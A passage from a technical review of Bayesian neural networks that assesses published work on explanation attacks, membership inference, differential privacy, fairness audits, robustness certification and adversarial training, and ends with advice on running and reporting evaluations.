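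Stable explanations could also be a by-product of stable predictions. To check this, Carbone and colleagues compared each image's overlap with how little its predicted probabilities changed. For ordinary networks, explanations were fragile even when the probabilities hardly changed. For Bayesian networks, the two kinds of stability were strongly correlated, especially with more posterior samples. They conclude that attacks which still change a Bayesian explanation probably follow genuine directions of change in the data. A weak attack could equally explain the correlation, because it would leave both the prediction and the explanation unchanged.

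The attacks share at least one fault with the group's earlier robustness tests. They target the average loss, because their FGSM formula for Bayesian networks sums the loss gradients of the sampled networks. Feng and colleagues re-examined the code for the 2020 robustness paper but not for this experiment, so it is unclear whether gradients that round to zero also affected these results. If they did, the scores could be badly inflated, because an image that the attack leaves unchanged gets a perfect overlap score of 1.

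Attacks aimed directly at the explanation avoid some of these problems. One reduces the relevance of the pixels that were originally most important, and another raises the relevance of a randomly chosen region. A third attack makes the map resemble that of a different image while keeping the prediction nearly constant:

$$\min_{\tilde x}\ \|R(\tilde x)-R(\hat x)\|^2+\gamma\,\|f(\tilde x)-f(x)\|^2,$$

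where $\hat x$ is the other image and $\gamma$ sets how strongly the attack preserves the prediction. Bayesian explanations were more stable under these attacks too, which is better evidence than the FGSM results. But the attacks ran for only ten steps, and the paper defines them for a single map. A strong attack on a Bayesian explanation would differentiate the averaged map.

The quality of the HMC samples is also uncertain. Carbone and colleagues list a step size of 0.5, 50,000 times the step size used in the large HMC study by Izmailov and colleagues. Unless the software shortened the steps automatically, the sampler probably rejected most of its proposals and returned many copies of the same weights.

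Carbone notes in her doctoral thesis, *Robustness and Interpretability of Neural Networks' Predictions under Adversarial Attacks* (2022), that individual samples remain vulnerable even in the theorem's limit, so quantile maps and clusters, which depend on them, may be easier to manipulate than the mean map. There is little direct evidence on this.

### Membership inference against a Bayesian network

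In a membership inference attack, someone who has a record, such as a patient's scan, uses a classifier's outputs to guess whether the record was in its training data. These attacks work because networks often give more confident predictions on records they were trained on. Researchers usually report the true positive rate, the share of training records that the attack identifies, at a low false positive rate such as 1%, because an attacker who reliably identifies a few people can do more harm than one who does slightly better than chance on everyone.

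Averaging over an exact posterior should limit how much one record can change its own prediction. Let $p$ be the probability that a sampled network gives to the record's true label, and let $\bar p$ and $\mathrm{Var}(p)$ be its mean and variance under the posterior trained without that record. Adding the record multiplies the posterior density of each weight setting by $p$, so the averaged probability becomes

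$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[p^2]}{\mathbb{E}[p]}=\bar p+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(p)}{\bar p}.$$

If the three samples with probabilities of 0.95, 0.60 and 0.10 are equally likely before training on the record, their average rises from 0.55 to 0.77 afterwards. Ordinary training that picked the best-fitting sample would give 0.95. Averaging narrows the confidence gap in this example, but the gap stays wide for records on which the samples disagree, which are often unusual. Cooling the posterior removes most of the benefit. At a temperature of 0.1, each sample's density is multiplied by $p^{10}$, and the averaged probability rises to about 0.95.

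Direct measurements suggest the opposite. *Who's Afraid of Thomas Bayes?* (Galinkin, 2021) compared ordinary networks with versions that used Monte Carlo dropout. The attacker trained a substitute network on similar data, collected its outputs for records inside and outside its training set, and used those outputs to train a second classifier to distinguish the two groups of records.

| Dataset and architecture | Attack accuracy, ordinary | Attack accuracy, dropout | Test accuracy, ordinary | Test accuracy, dropout |
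|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 63.9% | 64.7% | 98.5% | 98.0% |
| MNIST, ResNet-18 | 62.5% | 73.4% | 98.7% | 98.0% |
| CIFAR-10, LeNet-5 | 58.9% | 66.9% | 58.4% | 58.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 72.1% | 77.2% | 75.4% | 73.2% |

The attack was more accurate against the dropout version in all four pairs, by 1 to 11 percentage points. Galinkin suggests that the uncertainty reveals membership, because a network that is confident on familiar records and appropriately uncertain on new ones gives the attacker a clearer signal than one that is overconfident on both. He proposes returning only the top label and its probability, although users would then lose some of the information that a Bayesian model provides.

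The study covers only four pairs of networks, with untuned training settings. It reports overall accuracy, so it doesn't show how many records an attacker could identify with few false alarms. Dropout is also a poor approximation to the posterior, so the results don't contradict the calculation above. They do show that an engineer can't assume a network labelled "Bayesian" protects its training data.

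### Using a Bayesian model to run the attack

In *How does Bayesian Sampling help Membership Inference Attacks?* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), the attacker uses a Bayesian model against an ordinary network. The results therefore show how posterior samples can help an attack, but they don't measure how much a Bayesian classifier leaks about its training data.

Their method addresses a weakness of attacks that use one confidence threshold for every record. A network may predict an easy record confidently even if it never trained on it, while a moderately confident prediction on a hard record may be a sign of membership in the training data. An attacker therefore wants to know how confident a network would be about each record if it had not trained on that record. LiRA, an earlier attack, estimates this by training several reference networks on similar data.

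Liu and colleagues train only one reference network on data that exclude the target's training records, then draw $M$ sets of weights from a Laplace approximation around it. The score $s$ is the true label's logit minus the largest other logit. If $s_0$ is the target's score, and $\bar s$ and $\hat\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the sampled scores, the test statistic is

$$t=\frac{s_0-\bar s}{\hat\sigma\sqrt{1+1/M}}.$$

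A large positive $t$ suggests that the target trained on the record. With ten samples, a mean of 3, a standard deviation of 1.2 and a target score of 6, $t$ is about 2.4. If the test's assumptions hold, a record the target did not train on would produce a value this high about 2% of the time.

On CIFAR-100, the attack identified 35.75% of members at a false positive rate of 1%. Liu and colleagues report that it did 54% better than LiRA with an eighth of the computation. An attack with a single threshold for all records identified 2.9%.

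Posterior samples can't fully replace additional reference networks. With $K$ reference networks and $M$ samples from each, the variance of $s_0-\bar s$ for a non-member is

$$\Big(1+\frac1K\Big)\sigma_{\mathrm{inter}}^2+\Big(1+\frac1{KM}\Big)\sigma_{\mathrm{intra}}^2,$$

where $\sigma_{\mathrm{inter}}^2$ is the variance between networks trained on different datasets and $\sigma_{\mathrm{intra}}^2$ is the posterior variance for one dataset. Increasing $M$ reduces only the posterior term. The version with one reference network leaves the variance between datasets out of $\hat\sigma$, so its stated false positive rate may be too low. This doesn't affect comparisons at a measured false positive rate, but an auditor who relies on the p-values could accuse a model of using data it never saw.

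### The privacy of a posterior sample

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about a single record, whatever attack they use. A randomised procedure $\mathcal{A}$ is $(\lambda,\delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $\mathcal D$ and $\mathcal D'$ that differ in one record and any set of outputs $E$,

$$P(\mathcal A(\mathcal D)\in E)\le e^{\lambda}P(\mathcal A(\mathcal D')\in E)+\delta.$$

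Smaller values of $\lambda$ and $\delta$ give more privacy. Wang, Fienberg and Smola (2015), in *Privacy for Free*, proved that releasing one exact posterior sample satisfies this definition with $\lambda=4B$ and $\delta=0$ if the absolute log-likelihood of a record never exceeds $B$. Replacing one record changes the likelihood of any weight setting by a factor of at most $e^{2B}$. The replacement changes the normalising integral in Bayes' rule by at most the same factor, so the posterior density changes by a factor of at most $e^{4B}$.

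For a classifier, log-probabilities lie between $-B$ and 0, and the same proof gives the tighter value $\lambda = 2B$. But an ordinary softmax can make probabilities arbitrarily small, so no finite $B$ exists unless the engineer sets a minimum probability. If that minimum is 0.01, $B$ is 4.6 and $\lambda$ is 9.2. This guarantee is very weak, because replacing one record could still make an output 10,000 times as likely.

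Sampling at a higher temperature $T$ strengthens the privacy guarantee by dividing $\lambda$ by $T$. In this example, $\lambda=1$ requires $T=9.2$. In simple models with plenty of data, the released sample then has about 10 times the variance of the best non-private estimate. Cooling the posterior to $T=0.1$, as is done for some accurate Bayesian networks, would raise the bound on $\lambda$ from 9.2 to 92.

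Approximate samples weaken the guarantee further. Wang and colleagues show that if the sampler's distribution is within a distance $\delta$ of the exact posterior for every dataset, the guarantee becomes $(\lambda,(1+e^\lambda)\delta)$. At $\lambda=9.2$, the factor $1+e^\lambda$ is about 10,000. Keeping $(1+e^\lambda)\delta$ below $10^{-5}$ would then require a sampling error $\delta$ below $10^{-9}$, far smaller than anyone can verify for a neural network.

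A Bayesian classifier also needs many samples, and their privacy losses add up. If each sample has $\lambda=0.1$, releasing 100 gives a total of 10 by simple addition. A more refined bound gives 5.9 but adds $10^{-5}$ to $\delta$. A system can answer any number of queries from stored samples without further loss, but drawing new weights for each query keeps adding to the total. The guarantee comes from the randomness of sampling, so it doesn't cover the exact posterior predictive average, which is a fixed function of the training data.

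Wang and colleagues show that the noise SGLD adds at each training step can make the whole sequence of weights differentially private, even if the chain never reaches the posterior. This requires bounded gradients and enough noise, which can mean adding more early in training than SGLD normally would.

### Fairness measures for samples and for their average

Auditors measure fairness between groups or between individuals. Group fairness measures compare statistics such as the approval rates of men and women. *Individual Fairness Guarantees for Neural Networks* (2022) points out that a classifier can satisfy such a measure and still seem to treat a particular person unfairly. Individual fairness instead requires similar outputs for every pair of similar people.

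Each posterior sample has its own value for a fairness measure, so an auditor can report the mean and spread of those values. The averaged classifier's value may be quite different. In the following example, two equally weighted samples each estimate every loan applicant's probability of repayment, and the bank approves anyone whose probability is above 0.5.

| Classifier | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 | Approved in group A | Approved in group B | Gap |
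|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample 1 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Sample 2 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Averaged | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 100% | 0% | 100 points |

Each sample approves groups A and B at equal rates, but the averaged classifier approves everyone in group A and nobody in group B. The threshold causes this discrepancy. The difference between the groups' mean probabilities is 0.30 for each sample and for the average because it doesn't use a threshold.

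Averaging can also reduce a gap when the samples favour different groups. The averaged classifier makes the decisions that affect the bank's customers, so an audit should report that classifier's gap. The spread across samples shows how strongly the fairness result depends on uncertain weights, but it leaves out the error from testing on a limited number of people. There is little direct evidence on how group measures vary across the posteriors of real neural networks.

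For individual fairness, averaging has a guaranteed benefit. Let $p_s(x)$ be the probability of a favourable decision from sample $s$, and let $\bar p(x)$ be the average. For pairs of people within a distance $r$ on a chosen similarity measure,

$$\max_{d(x',x'')\le r}\big|\bar p(x')-\bar p(x'')\big|\ \le\ \frac1S\sum_s\,\max_{d(x',x'')\le r}\big|p_s(x')-p_s(x'')\big|.$$

The averaged classifier's worst gap therefore can't exceed the mean of the samples' worst gaps. If two samples' predictions change by +0.3 and −0.1 for the same pair, the average changes by only 0.1. This inequality holds for any ensemble and doesn't show that a Bayesian average is fairer than a separately trained ordinary network.

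Doherty, Wicker and colleagues (2023), in *Individual Fairness in Bayesian Neural Networks*, made that comparison on Adult and Folktables, two standard fairness datasets, with gender as the sensitive attribute. They adapted FGSM and PGD to search for a similar person with a very different prediction. One of their similarity measures weights each feature by its correlation with gender, and the other also accounts for correlations between features.

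HMC networks had smaller gaps than ordinary networks in the great majority of architectures. Networks trained with variational inference usually did too, except under one combination of attack and similarity measure on the Adult dataset. Wider networks were generally less fair, while deeper ones were often fairer.

To separate the effect of averaging from that of training, Doherty and colleagues attacked 100 test points using averages of 1 to 50 posterior samples. Even one Bayesian sample was fairer than a deep ensemble, so averaging can't explain the whole difference. Increasing the number of HMC samples from 1 to 50 roughly halved the measured bias, while enlarging the deep ensemble barely changed it. The ensemble's members may have shared the same biases, in which case averaging them would remove little of the bias.

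However, the fairness attack follows the gradient of the average loss, which is correct for a single sample but may not be for 50. Part of the apparent improvement could therefore come from a weaker attack. The deep ensemble's flat result is evidence against this explanation but doesn't rule it out, because this gradient is close to the correct one when the ensemble's members agree. The attack also pushes each prediction only away from its label, whereas individual fairness concerns changes in either direction.

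Doherty and colleagues also give a formula for how many people to test. Estimating the share of people treated fairly to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes 738 random test points. That margin covers only the error from sampling people. If the search misses an unfairly treated neighbour, testing more people won't correct the mistake, so the measured gaps are lower bounds on the true ones. A stronger test would differentiate the averaged probability directly, search for both increases and decreases, and use the same procedure for every type of network.

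## Can robustness of the averaged prediction be certified or trained?

A certificate proves that no damaging input exists within a stated perturbation size, whereas a failed attack shows only that one search didn't find one. Researchers can certify small Bayesian networks, but so far only for perturbations far smaller than those used in standard attacks. Training against attacks can raise robust accuracy much more, but it changes the distribution over weights that the classifier uses to average its predictions.

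### Two guarantees that can disagree

Let $T$ be the set of all inputs within the budget around an image $x$, and let $y$ be the correct label. Wicker, Patane and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks*, define two guarantees. Probabilistic robustness is the posterior probability that a single sampled network is right everywhere in $T$:

$$P_{\text{safe}}=P_{\theta\mid\mathcal D}\Big(\arg\max_k p(k\mid x',\theta)=y\ \text{ for every }x'\in T\Big).$$

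Decision robustness concerns the averaged classifier and requires that

$$\arg\max_k p(k\mid x',\mathcal D)=y\quad\text{for every }x'\in T.$$

A high $P_{\text{safe}}$ does not guarantee a robust decision. In a two-class problem, suppose that safe networks hold 75% of the posterior mass, but at some input in $T$ they give the correct label a probability of 0.51. If the remaining networks give that label zero probability, the averaged probability is 0.38, so the classifier picks the wrong label.

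The decision can also be robust when $P_{\text{safe}}$ is zero. For example, three equally weighted networks may each be fooled by a different input in $T$, with no input fooling more than one of them. If a fooled network gives the correct label a probability of at least 0.1 and the others give it at least 0.9, the average never falls below 0.63, so the predicted label never changes.

$P_{\text{safe}}$ suits a system that draws one network for each query. If the attacker must choose the input before the draw, the system answers correctly with probability at least $P_{\text{safe}}$. For a classifier that averages the networks' predictions, decision robustness is the relevant guarantee.

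### Certifying with boxes of weights

*Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020) introduced a way to calculate a lower bound on $P_{\text{safe}}$, and Wicker and colleagues extended it to the averaged decision. The method draws a weight vector from the posterior and builds a box around it, giving each weight an interval whose width is usually a multiple of that weight's posterior standard deviation.

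The next step bounds the output of every network in the box on every input in $T$ at once. Interval bound propagation does this layer by layer. If a weight lies between 0.5 and 0.7 and its input lies between −1 and 2, the four products of the end points are −0.5, −0.7, 1.0 and 1.4, so the product lies between −0.7 and 1.4. Adding these ranges gives bounds on each neuron's input, and applying the activation function to those bounds gives bounds on its output. Linear bound propagation replaces the constant bounds with linear functions, which usually gives tighter bounds but takes more computation.

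If the correct label still has the highest score under the worst-case output within these bounds, every network in the box is safe. With mean-field variational inference, the posterior mass of a box is a product of one-dimensional Gaussian probabilities, one for each weight. Adding the masses of disjoint safe boxes gives a lower bound on $P_{\text{safe}}$.

For the averaged prediction, the boxes $J_i$ needn't be safe. Each contributes its worst probability for the correct label, and the posterior mass outside the boxes contributes zero:

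$$p(y\mid x',\mathcal D)\ \ge\ \sum_i P(J_i)\min_{x''\in T,\ \theta\in J_i}p(y\mid x'',\theta).$$

Suppose three disjoint safe boxes have masses of 0.30, 0.25 and 0.20. Then $P_{\text{safe}}$ is at least 0.75. If every network in them gives the correct label a probability of at least 0.9 throughout $T$, the averaged probability of that label is at least $0.75\times0.9=0.675$. No other label can have an averaged probability above 0.325, so the decision is certified. With a minimum of 0.6 instead of 0.9, the bound would be 0.45, which isn't enough to certify a two-class decision. If two of the boxes shared a mass of 0.10, the union of all three would have a mass of 0.65, and the bound with the 0.9 minimum would fall to 0.585.

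HMC and deep ensembles produce a finite set of weights, so each box can shrink to a single point with mass $1/S$. The certificate then covers exactly the average the classifier outputs, but not the exact posterior.

The bound can be very loose because it takes each network's minimum separately. In the example, the three networks have different weak points and each has a minimum of about 0.1, so the bound is also about 0.1, although the true average never falls below 0.63. The method can't account for networks failing at different inputs, which is one of the main reasons averaging could help.

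### Why the mass disappears in large networks

*Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Batten, Hosseini and Lomuscio, 2024) shows that fixed-size boxes hold almost none of the posterior in a large network. An interval of three standard deviations on either side of the mean contains 99.7% of a Gaussian. A box built from such intervals for 1,000 independent weights contains about 7% of the mass. For an MNIST network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons, which has 101,770 weights and biases, the box contains less than $10^{-119}$ of the mass. Extending the intervals to five standard deviations on either side would raise this to 94%, but bounds over such a wide box are useful only if the posterior is very narrow.

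They also found an error in the code for the 2020 paper. The correct calculation multiplies probabilities across weights to get the mass of each box, then adds the masses. The code instead combined each weight's intervals across boxes, then multiplied the resulting probabilities. Suppose two weights can each independently be low or high with probability 0.5, and the safe boxes are "both low" and "both high". Their total mass is 0.5. The code returns 1 because combining the intervals covers each weight's full range, which includes the mixed combinations that nobody verified.

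Batten and colleagues corrected the code and proposed growing each box until verification fails. Their best version uses gradients with respect to the weights to extend the box further in directions that appear safe. The table gives the average certified lower bound on $P_{\text{safe}}$ for some of their networks.

| Network | Input budget | Clean accuracy | Fixed boxes, corrected | Growing boxes with gradients |
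|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 layer of 128 | 0.025 | 96% | 26.0% | 58.4% |
| MNIST, 1 layer of 512 | 0.025 | 94% | 10.0% | 37.3% |
| MNIST, 2 layers of 256 | 0.001 | 92% | 72.0% | 74.0% |
| MNIST, 2 layers of 1,024 | 0.001 | 68% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| MNIST, 2 layers of 50, wider posterior | 0.01 | 96% | 58.6% | 71.8% |
| MNIST, 2 layers of 150, wider posterior | 0.001 | 92% | 49.8% | 56.4% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 0 | 72% | 22.0% | 35.6% |

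The attack budget for CIFAR-10 is zero, so that row covers only variation in the weights. Only the last three layers of the CIFAR-10 network have a posterior.

The four MNIST networks without the "wider posterior" label came from the 2020 paper, and their weights have posterior standard deviations of about $10^{-5}$. Networks drawn from such a narrow posterior are nearly identical, so certifying them is close to certifying a point-estimate network. The two wider posteriors, with standard deviations of about $10^{-3}$, are a better test, but their networks are small.

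### Certified radii and their cost

A certified radius is the largest budget at which the proof still holds for a given image. *BNN-DP* (Adams, Patanè and colleagues, 2023) calculates it for the averaged decision without dividing up the weight space. Working backwards from the output, it uses piecewise-linear functions to bound the expected final probability as a function of each layer's inputs, averaging over that layer's Gaussian weights. The box method instead takes the worst combination of weights in each box.

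On one-layer networks with 64 neurons, the average certified radius over 100 test images was 0.0150 on MNIST and 0.0128 on Fashion-MNIST. It fell to 0.0131 and 0.0092 with 512 neurons, and to 0.0032 and 0.0015 with three layers of 64. The MNIST attacks by Feng and colleagues used a budget of 0.3, 20 times the largest of these radii. The true radius may be larger than the certified one, because a failed proof doesn't mean that a damaging input exists.

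Adams and colleagues' method certified larger radii for fully connected networks than an earlier method based on Lagrangian optimisation, and took less time. The earlier method cuts off each weight's distribution at a fixed number of standard deviations. With two layers of 48 neurons and a cutoff of three standard deviations, it covers only 0.1% of the posterior, so its guarantee does not apply to the full average.

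Wicker and colleagues report much larger radii for the box method. For an MNIST network with 128 hidden neurons, the lower bound on the correct label's averaged probability stayed above 0.5 on average for perturbations up to 0.075. Certifying each image took about 25 seconds on one processor core. They also certified that the digit classifier stays uncertain on Fashion-MNIST images, where no perturbation up to 0.06 could make it give any label a probability above 0.4.

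However, the settings the paper describes seem incompatible with these results. The network for a dataset of concrete strength has eight inputs and 100 hidden neurons, which gives it 1,001 weights and biases. The certificates use ten boxes that extend two standard deviations each way. By the paper's formula for independent Gaussian weights, ten such boxes hold less than $10^{-19}$ of the posterior, yet the paper reports certifying that $P_{\text{safe}}$ exceeds 0.7. The MNIST settings, with five boxes of 2.5 standard deviations, have the same problem. Either the paper describes the settings incorrectly or an error like the one in the 2020 code inflated the masses. Until someone recalculates them, the radii for networks trained with variational inference are weak evidence.

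The HMC results don't depend on this calculation, because each stored sample has a known mass. In an aircraft collision-avoidance task, HMC networks had higher certified lower bounds than variational ones, and computing a single bound took 0.073 seconds for HMC and 0.544 seconds for the variational networks. Wicker and colleagues interpret the higher bounds as greater robustness. But the variational bound counts all posterior mass outside the boxes as zero, while the HMC bound has no such loss, so the comparison favours HMC even if the two classifiers are equally robust.

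A statistical guarantee avoids calculating box masses. *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) estimates probabilistic robustness by sampling networks and analysing them with methods for point-estimate networks. As with the people in the fairness audits, 738 random networks are enough for a margin of 5 percentage points at 95% confidence, however many weights each network has. The result could be wrong 5% of the time, which may be unacceptable in an aircraft, but it is often more informative than a guaranteed lower bound of zero. The method also needs a verifier that can decide whether each sampled network is safe.

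### Training against attacks

Adversarial training fits a network to attacked versions of its training images. Liu, Li and colleagues (2019) combined it with variational inference in *Adv-BNN*. At each step, the algorithm perturbs the images to raise the loss, then updates the distribution over weights to fit the perturbed images. They reported that this made networks more robust than ordinary adversarial training did.

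Roland Zimmermann (2019) disputed this in a published comment. He argued that an attack on a network with random weights has to take the randomness into account, and repeated the evaluation with an attack that did. He found no strong evidence that the Bayesian version was more robust than its non-Bayesian counterpart. Both networks were adversarially trained, so his criticism concerns how much robustness the distribution over weights added, not whether adversarial training worked.

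Doan and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Learning with Information Gain Provably Bounds Risk for a Robust Adversarial Defense*, argued that such training can make the sampled networks too similar, and added a mechanism to keep them different. They also penalised differences between the information gained from a clean image and its attacked version. Information gain is closely related to mutual information, so the penalty discourages the networks from disagreeing more about the attacked image than about the clean one. This helps if the networks agree on the correct label, but if they agree on a wrong one, it removes the disagreement that a detector would need.

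In *Bayesian Inference with Certifiable Adversarial Robustness* (2021), Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues trained networks for certified robustness by using bound propagation to include worst-case predictions in the likelihood. Weights then get a high likelihood only if the correct label keeps a high probability throughout the region around each training image. Feng and colleagues found faults in the attack code for this work, but these don't affect the certificates, which are computed without an attack.

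This training can make certification possible where it otherwise fails, but it may reduce accuracy. In the 2023 experiments, Wicker and colleagues used it on a convolutional network with 471,000 parameters that distinguished two kinds of German traffic sign. At a budget of 2/255, they certified 53.8% of 250 test images as correct, taking about 34 seconds per certificate. Test accuracy was only 72%, on a task where guessing would score about 50% if the classes were balanced. Without the training, accuracy was 98%, but they couldn't certify any of the images. The certified share also depends on box masses under variational inference, so it warrants the same caution as the MNIST radii.

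### The objection that training changes the posterior

Training on worst cases replaces the ordinary posterior with something like

$$\tilde p(\theta)\propto p(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^N\min_{x'\in T_i}p(y_i\mid x',\theta).$$

This distribution favours weights that resist attack, even if other weights explain the data better, so its spread no longer represents uncertainty about the weights given the original model and data. If the resulting classifier is robust, that is evidence that adversarial training works, not that averaging over the ordinary posterior protects a network.

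A further technical problem is that the worst-case probabilities may not sum to 1. Suppose that, within the budget, a two-class network's probability for class 1 ranges from 0.4 to 0.8. The worst case is then 0.4 for class 1 and 0.2 for class 2. These sum to 0.6, so they aren't a probability distribution over labels, and no process that generates labels has this likelihood. Bayes' rule therefore loses its usual meaning, even if the formula still produces useful weights.

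Some methods change the target in a more justifiable way. Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2021), in *Infinite Time Horizon Safety of Bayesian Neural Networks*, remove unsafe weights from the posterior. If the removed set is fixed, this is equivalent to starting from a prior that excludes those weights, so it is still Bayesian inference with an explicit safety assumption. The guarantee then applies to the reduced posterior, and accuracy could fall if most of the weights that fit the data well are unsafe.

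A sampler used for adversarial training may have no valid target distribution. *Bayesian Adversarial Learning* (Ye and Zhu, 2018) alternates between drawing attacked data given the weights and drawing weights given the attacked data. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* proves that no joint distribution has both of these conditional distributions, so the algorithm's samples don't come from a posterior, though it may still improve robustness.

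### Modelling the attacker explicitly

The same 2025 paper answers the objection by making the attacker part of the probability model. An adversarial channel $p(x'\mid x,\theta)$ describes how an attacker might change a clean input $x$ into $x'$. It can depend on the weights $\theta$, because the attacker may know them, and it can represent uncertainty about the method of attack. The paper develops one defence for training and another for prediction.

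The training defence assumes that each label comes from an unobserved, attacked version of the image. The likelihood of a label averages over the possible attacks:

$$p_{\text{rob}}(y\mid x,\theta)=\int p(y\mid x',\theta)\,p(x'\mid x,\theta)\,dx'.$$

Multiplying the prior by this likelihood gives what the paper calls the robust posterior. Unlike worst-case values, the likelihood's probabilities sum to one over the labels, as long as the channel doesn't depend on the label, as it would if the attack used the true label. Ordinary adversarial training is the limiting case with a single deterministic attack and a single set of weights.

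This answers the technical objection but not all of the original one. The robust posterior is a genuine posterior for a different model, so it doesn't measure uncertainty under the ordinary one. That different model is also partly fictional, since people labelled only the clean images. Its advantage is that critics can see and dispute the assumption.

The implementation also differs from the model. Variational inference uses the logarithm of the averaged probability, which is hard to estimate, so the main method replaces it with the average of the logarithms. If two equally likely attacks leave the true label with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the model's likelihood is 0.5, but the average logarithm corresponds to the geometric mean of the two probabilities, 0.3. This penalises the more damaging attack more heavily, but the wrong label also gets 0.3, so the values again fail to sum to one.

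The prediction defence doesn't change training and instead tries to infer the original input. In its simplest form, it weights every training image by the probability that the channel would turn it into the observed one, then averages the network's predictions on those images. An online version also gives more weight to posterior samples that better explain the observed image. Both versions need access to the training set and a formula for the channel's probabilities, and many realistic attacks have no such formula.

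The classification experiments used Bayesian convolutional networks on MNIST. The table gives results for perturbations of Euclidean length up to 2. The last column is the negative log-likelihood under PGD, where lower is better.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Under 50-step PGD | Under PGD+ | Loss under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 6% | 53% | 16.3 |
| Conventional adversarial training | 87% | 14% | 60% | 14.9 |
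| One-step attack with added noise | 96% | 67% | 84% | 3.6 |
| Mixture of attacks | 97% | 70% | 87% | 2.9 |
| Attacks from a trained network | 96% | 60% | 83% | 4.6 |
| Inferring the input, online | 89% | 81% | 84% | 4.1 |
| Inferring the input, offline | 87% | 77% | 85% | 10.7 |

All the training defences in the table used half clean and half attacked images. Without the clean half, the network that learned from a trained attacker had only 59% clean accuracy. Adding Gaussian noise to the one-step attack raised accuracy under PGD from 14% to 67%, so randomness in the channel appears to matter a great deal. But the conventional baseline also trained on one-step attacks. It would have been stronger with the multi-step adversarial training that Mądry and colleagues made standard, and the table doesn't show whether the Bayesian framework improves on that.

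Inferring the input gave the highest accuracy under PGD, but the predicted probabilities were poor. The offline version had a loss of 10.2 even on clean images, compared with 0.2 for training on a mixture of attacks. Such a classifier may choose the right label fairly often but give the right label an extremely low probability when it chooses wrongly.

The defences also worked on regression. In predicting wine quality, PGD raised the undefended network's typical error from 0.75 to 15.2. The error rose only from 0.74 to 1.09 after training on a mixture of attacks, and stayed between 0.79 and 0.90 after training against a learned attacker.

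### Training the uncertainty as well as the label

A network that keeps its accuracy under attack can still be confident when it is wrong. The 2025 framework's test for this used a mixture of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST images, with the digits attacked to raise their predictive entropy and the clothing attacked to lower it. The system then rejected the half of the images with the highest entropy. At every attack strength, networks trained on mixed or learned attacks were more accurate on the remaining images than the defences that infer the input.

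This covers only part of the threat. Feng and colleagues designed PGD+ to produce confident errors, but in the 2025 experiments its second stage appears to raise the entropy instead. That can undo the first stage by returning probability to the correct label, which would explain why the undefended network was right 53% of the time under PGD+ and only 6% under PGD. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about confident errors on attacked digits.

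Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026), in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, studied such errors directly in networks with one fixed set of weights. They compared many adversarial training methods under the same conditions, using AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks. Several methods raised robust accuracy but made the uncertainty scores worse at separating correct answers from errors. A system that declines to answer when uncertain could therefore gain little from these methods, or even make more mistakes on the inputs it answers.

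Their own method, evidential adversarial training, outputs the parameters $\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_K$ of a Dirichlet distribution over class probabilities. The predicted probability of class $k$ is $\alpha_k/\sum_j\alpha_j$, and the system declines to answer when the entropy of these probabilities is high. During training, PGD searches for the perturbation that changes the values $\eta_k=\log\alpha_k$ the most, whether or not it changes the label. The network then minimises

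$$L_{\text{clean}}+\beta\,D(\eta,\eta^{\text{adv}}),$$

where $D$ measures the change in $\eta$ and $\beta$ sets how strongly to penalise it.

Keeping $\eta$ stable protects both the label and its confidence. If no $\eta_k$ changes by more than $\rho$, each class probability changes by at most a factor of $e^{2\rho}$. With $\rho=0.1$, a probability of 0.60 stays between 0.49 and 0.73. PGD may miss a perturbation that causes a larger change, so this bound isn't a certificate for the trained network. On CIFAR-10, Sournac and colleagues report a better combination of robustness and uncertainty than earlier adversarial training methods achieved.

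They call the Dirichlet distribution a posterior, but it comes from a single network, as in the CLIP study, not from a posterior over weights. They acknowledge theoretical work showing that networks may not learn such distributions faithfully. An engineer could apply the same penalty to the averaged prediction of a Bayesian network, but the 2026 results don't show whether averaging over weights would improve on it.

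## How should an evaluation of a Bayesian classifier be run and reported?

An evaluation should test the output that users will receive, because an averaged prediction, a single posterior sample and a point-estimate network can respond differently to the same attack. The evaluator can work in this order:

1. Name the deployed output, and state whether the system stores its posterior samples or draws new ones for each query.
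2. Fix the prior, temperature, inference method and number of samples.
3. Measure accuracy, log-likelihood and calibration on clean test data.
4. Attack the averaged prediction, using the gradient of its own loss.
5. Attack the uncertainty, if the system uses it to decline inputs.
6. Run the same tests on suitable baselines.

An evaluator should fix the number of samples in advance to avoid picking the number that happens to give the best result. The evaluator should also state the threat model in advance, including the attacker's goal, knowledge and perturbation budget. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that a claim of robustness without a threat model is often untestable or trivial to refute.

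### Sample counts and sources of error

If the true label's probability has a standard deviation of 0.2 across posterior samples, the average has a standard error of about 0.063 with 10 independent samples and 0.02 with 100. Whether this error matters depends on how close the input is to the decision boundary. In a two-class problem where the exact average is 0.55, ten samples give the wrong label about 21% of the time, and a hundred give it less than 1% of the time. Successive HMC samples are correlated, so they reduce the error less than independent samples would. If a hundred of them are equivalent to 25 independent samples, the standard error is 0.04.

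Most clean images need fewer samples. Däubener and Fischer measured an average standard deviation of 0.019 for a variational network on Fashion-MNIST, and 0.015 and 0.020 for two dropout networks on CIFAR-10 (*How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks*, 2022). With these values, ten samples give a standard error of about 0.006. But attacks push images towards the decision boundary, where the samples often disagree more, so the evaluator should use attacked images to choose the number of samples.

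Robust accuracy also varies between training runs and between test sets, and more posterior samples reduce neither kind of variation.

| Source of error | How to measure it | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Finite number of posterior samples | Redraw the samples from one trained posterior | More samples |
| Training run | Repeat the inference with new random seeds | More runs |
| Finite test set | Compute a binomial standard error | More test images |

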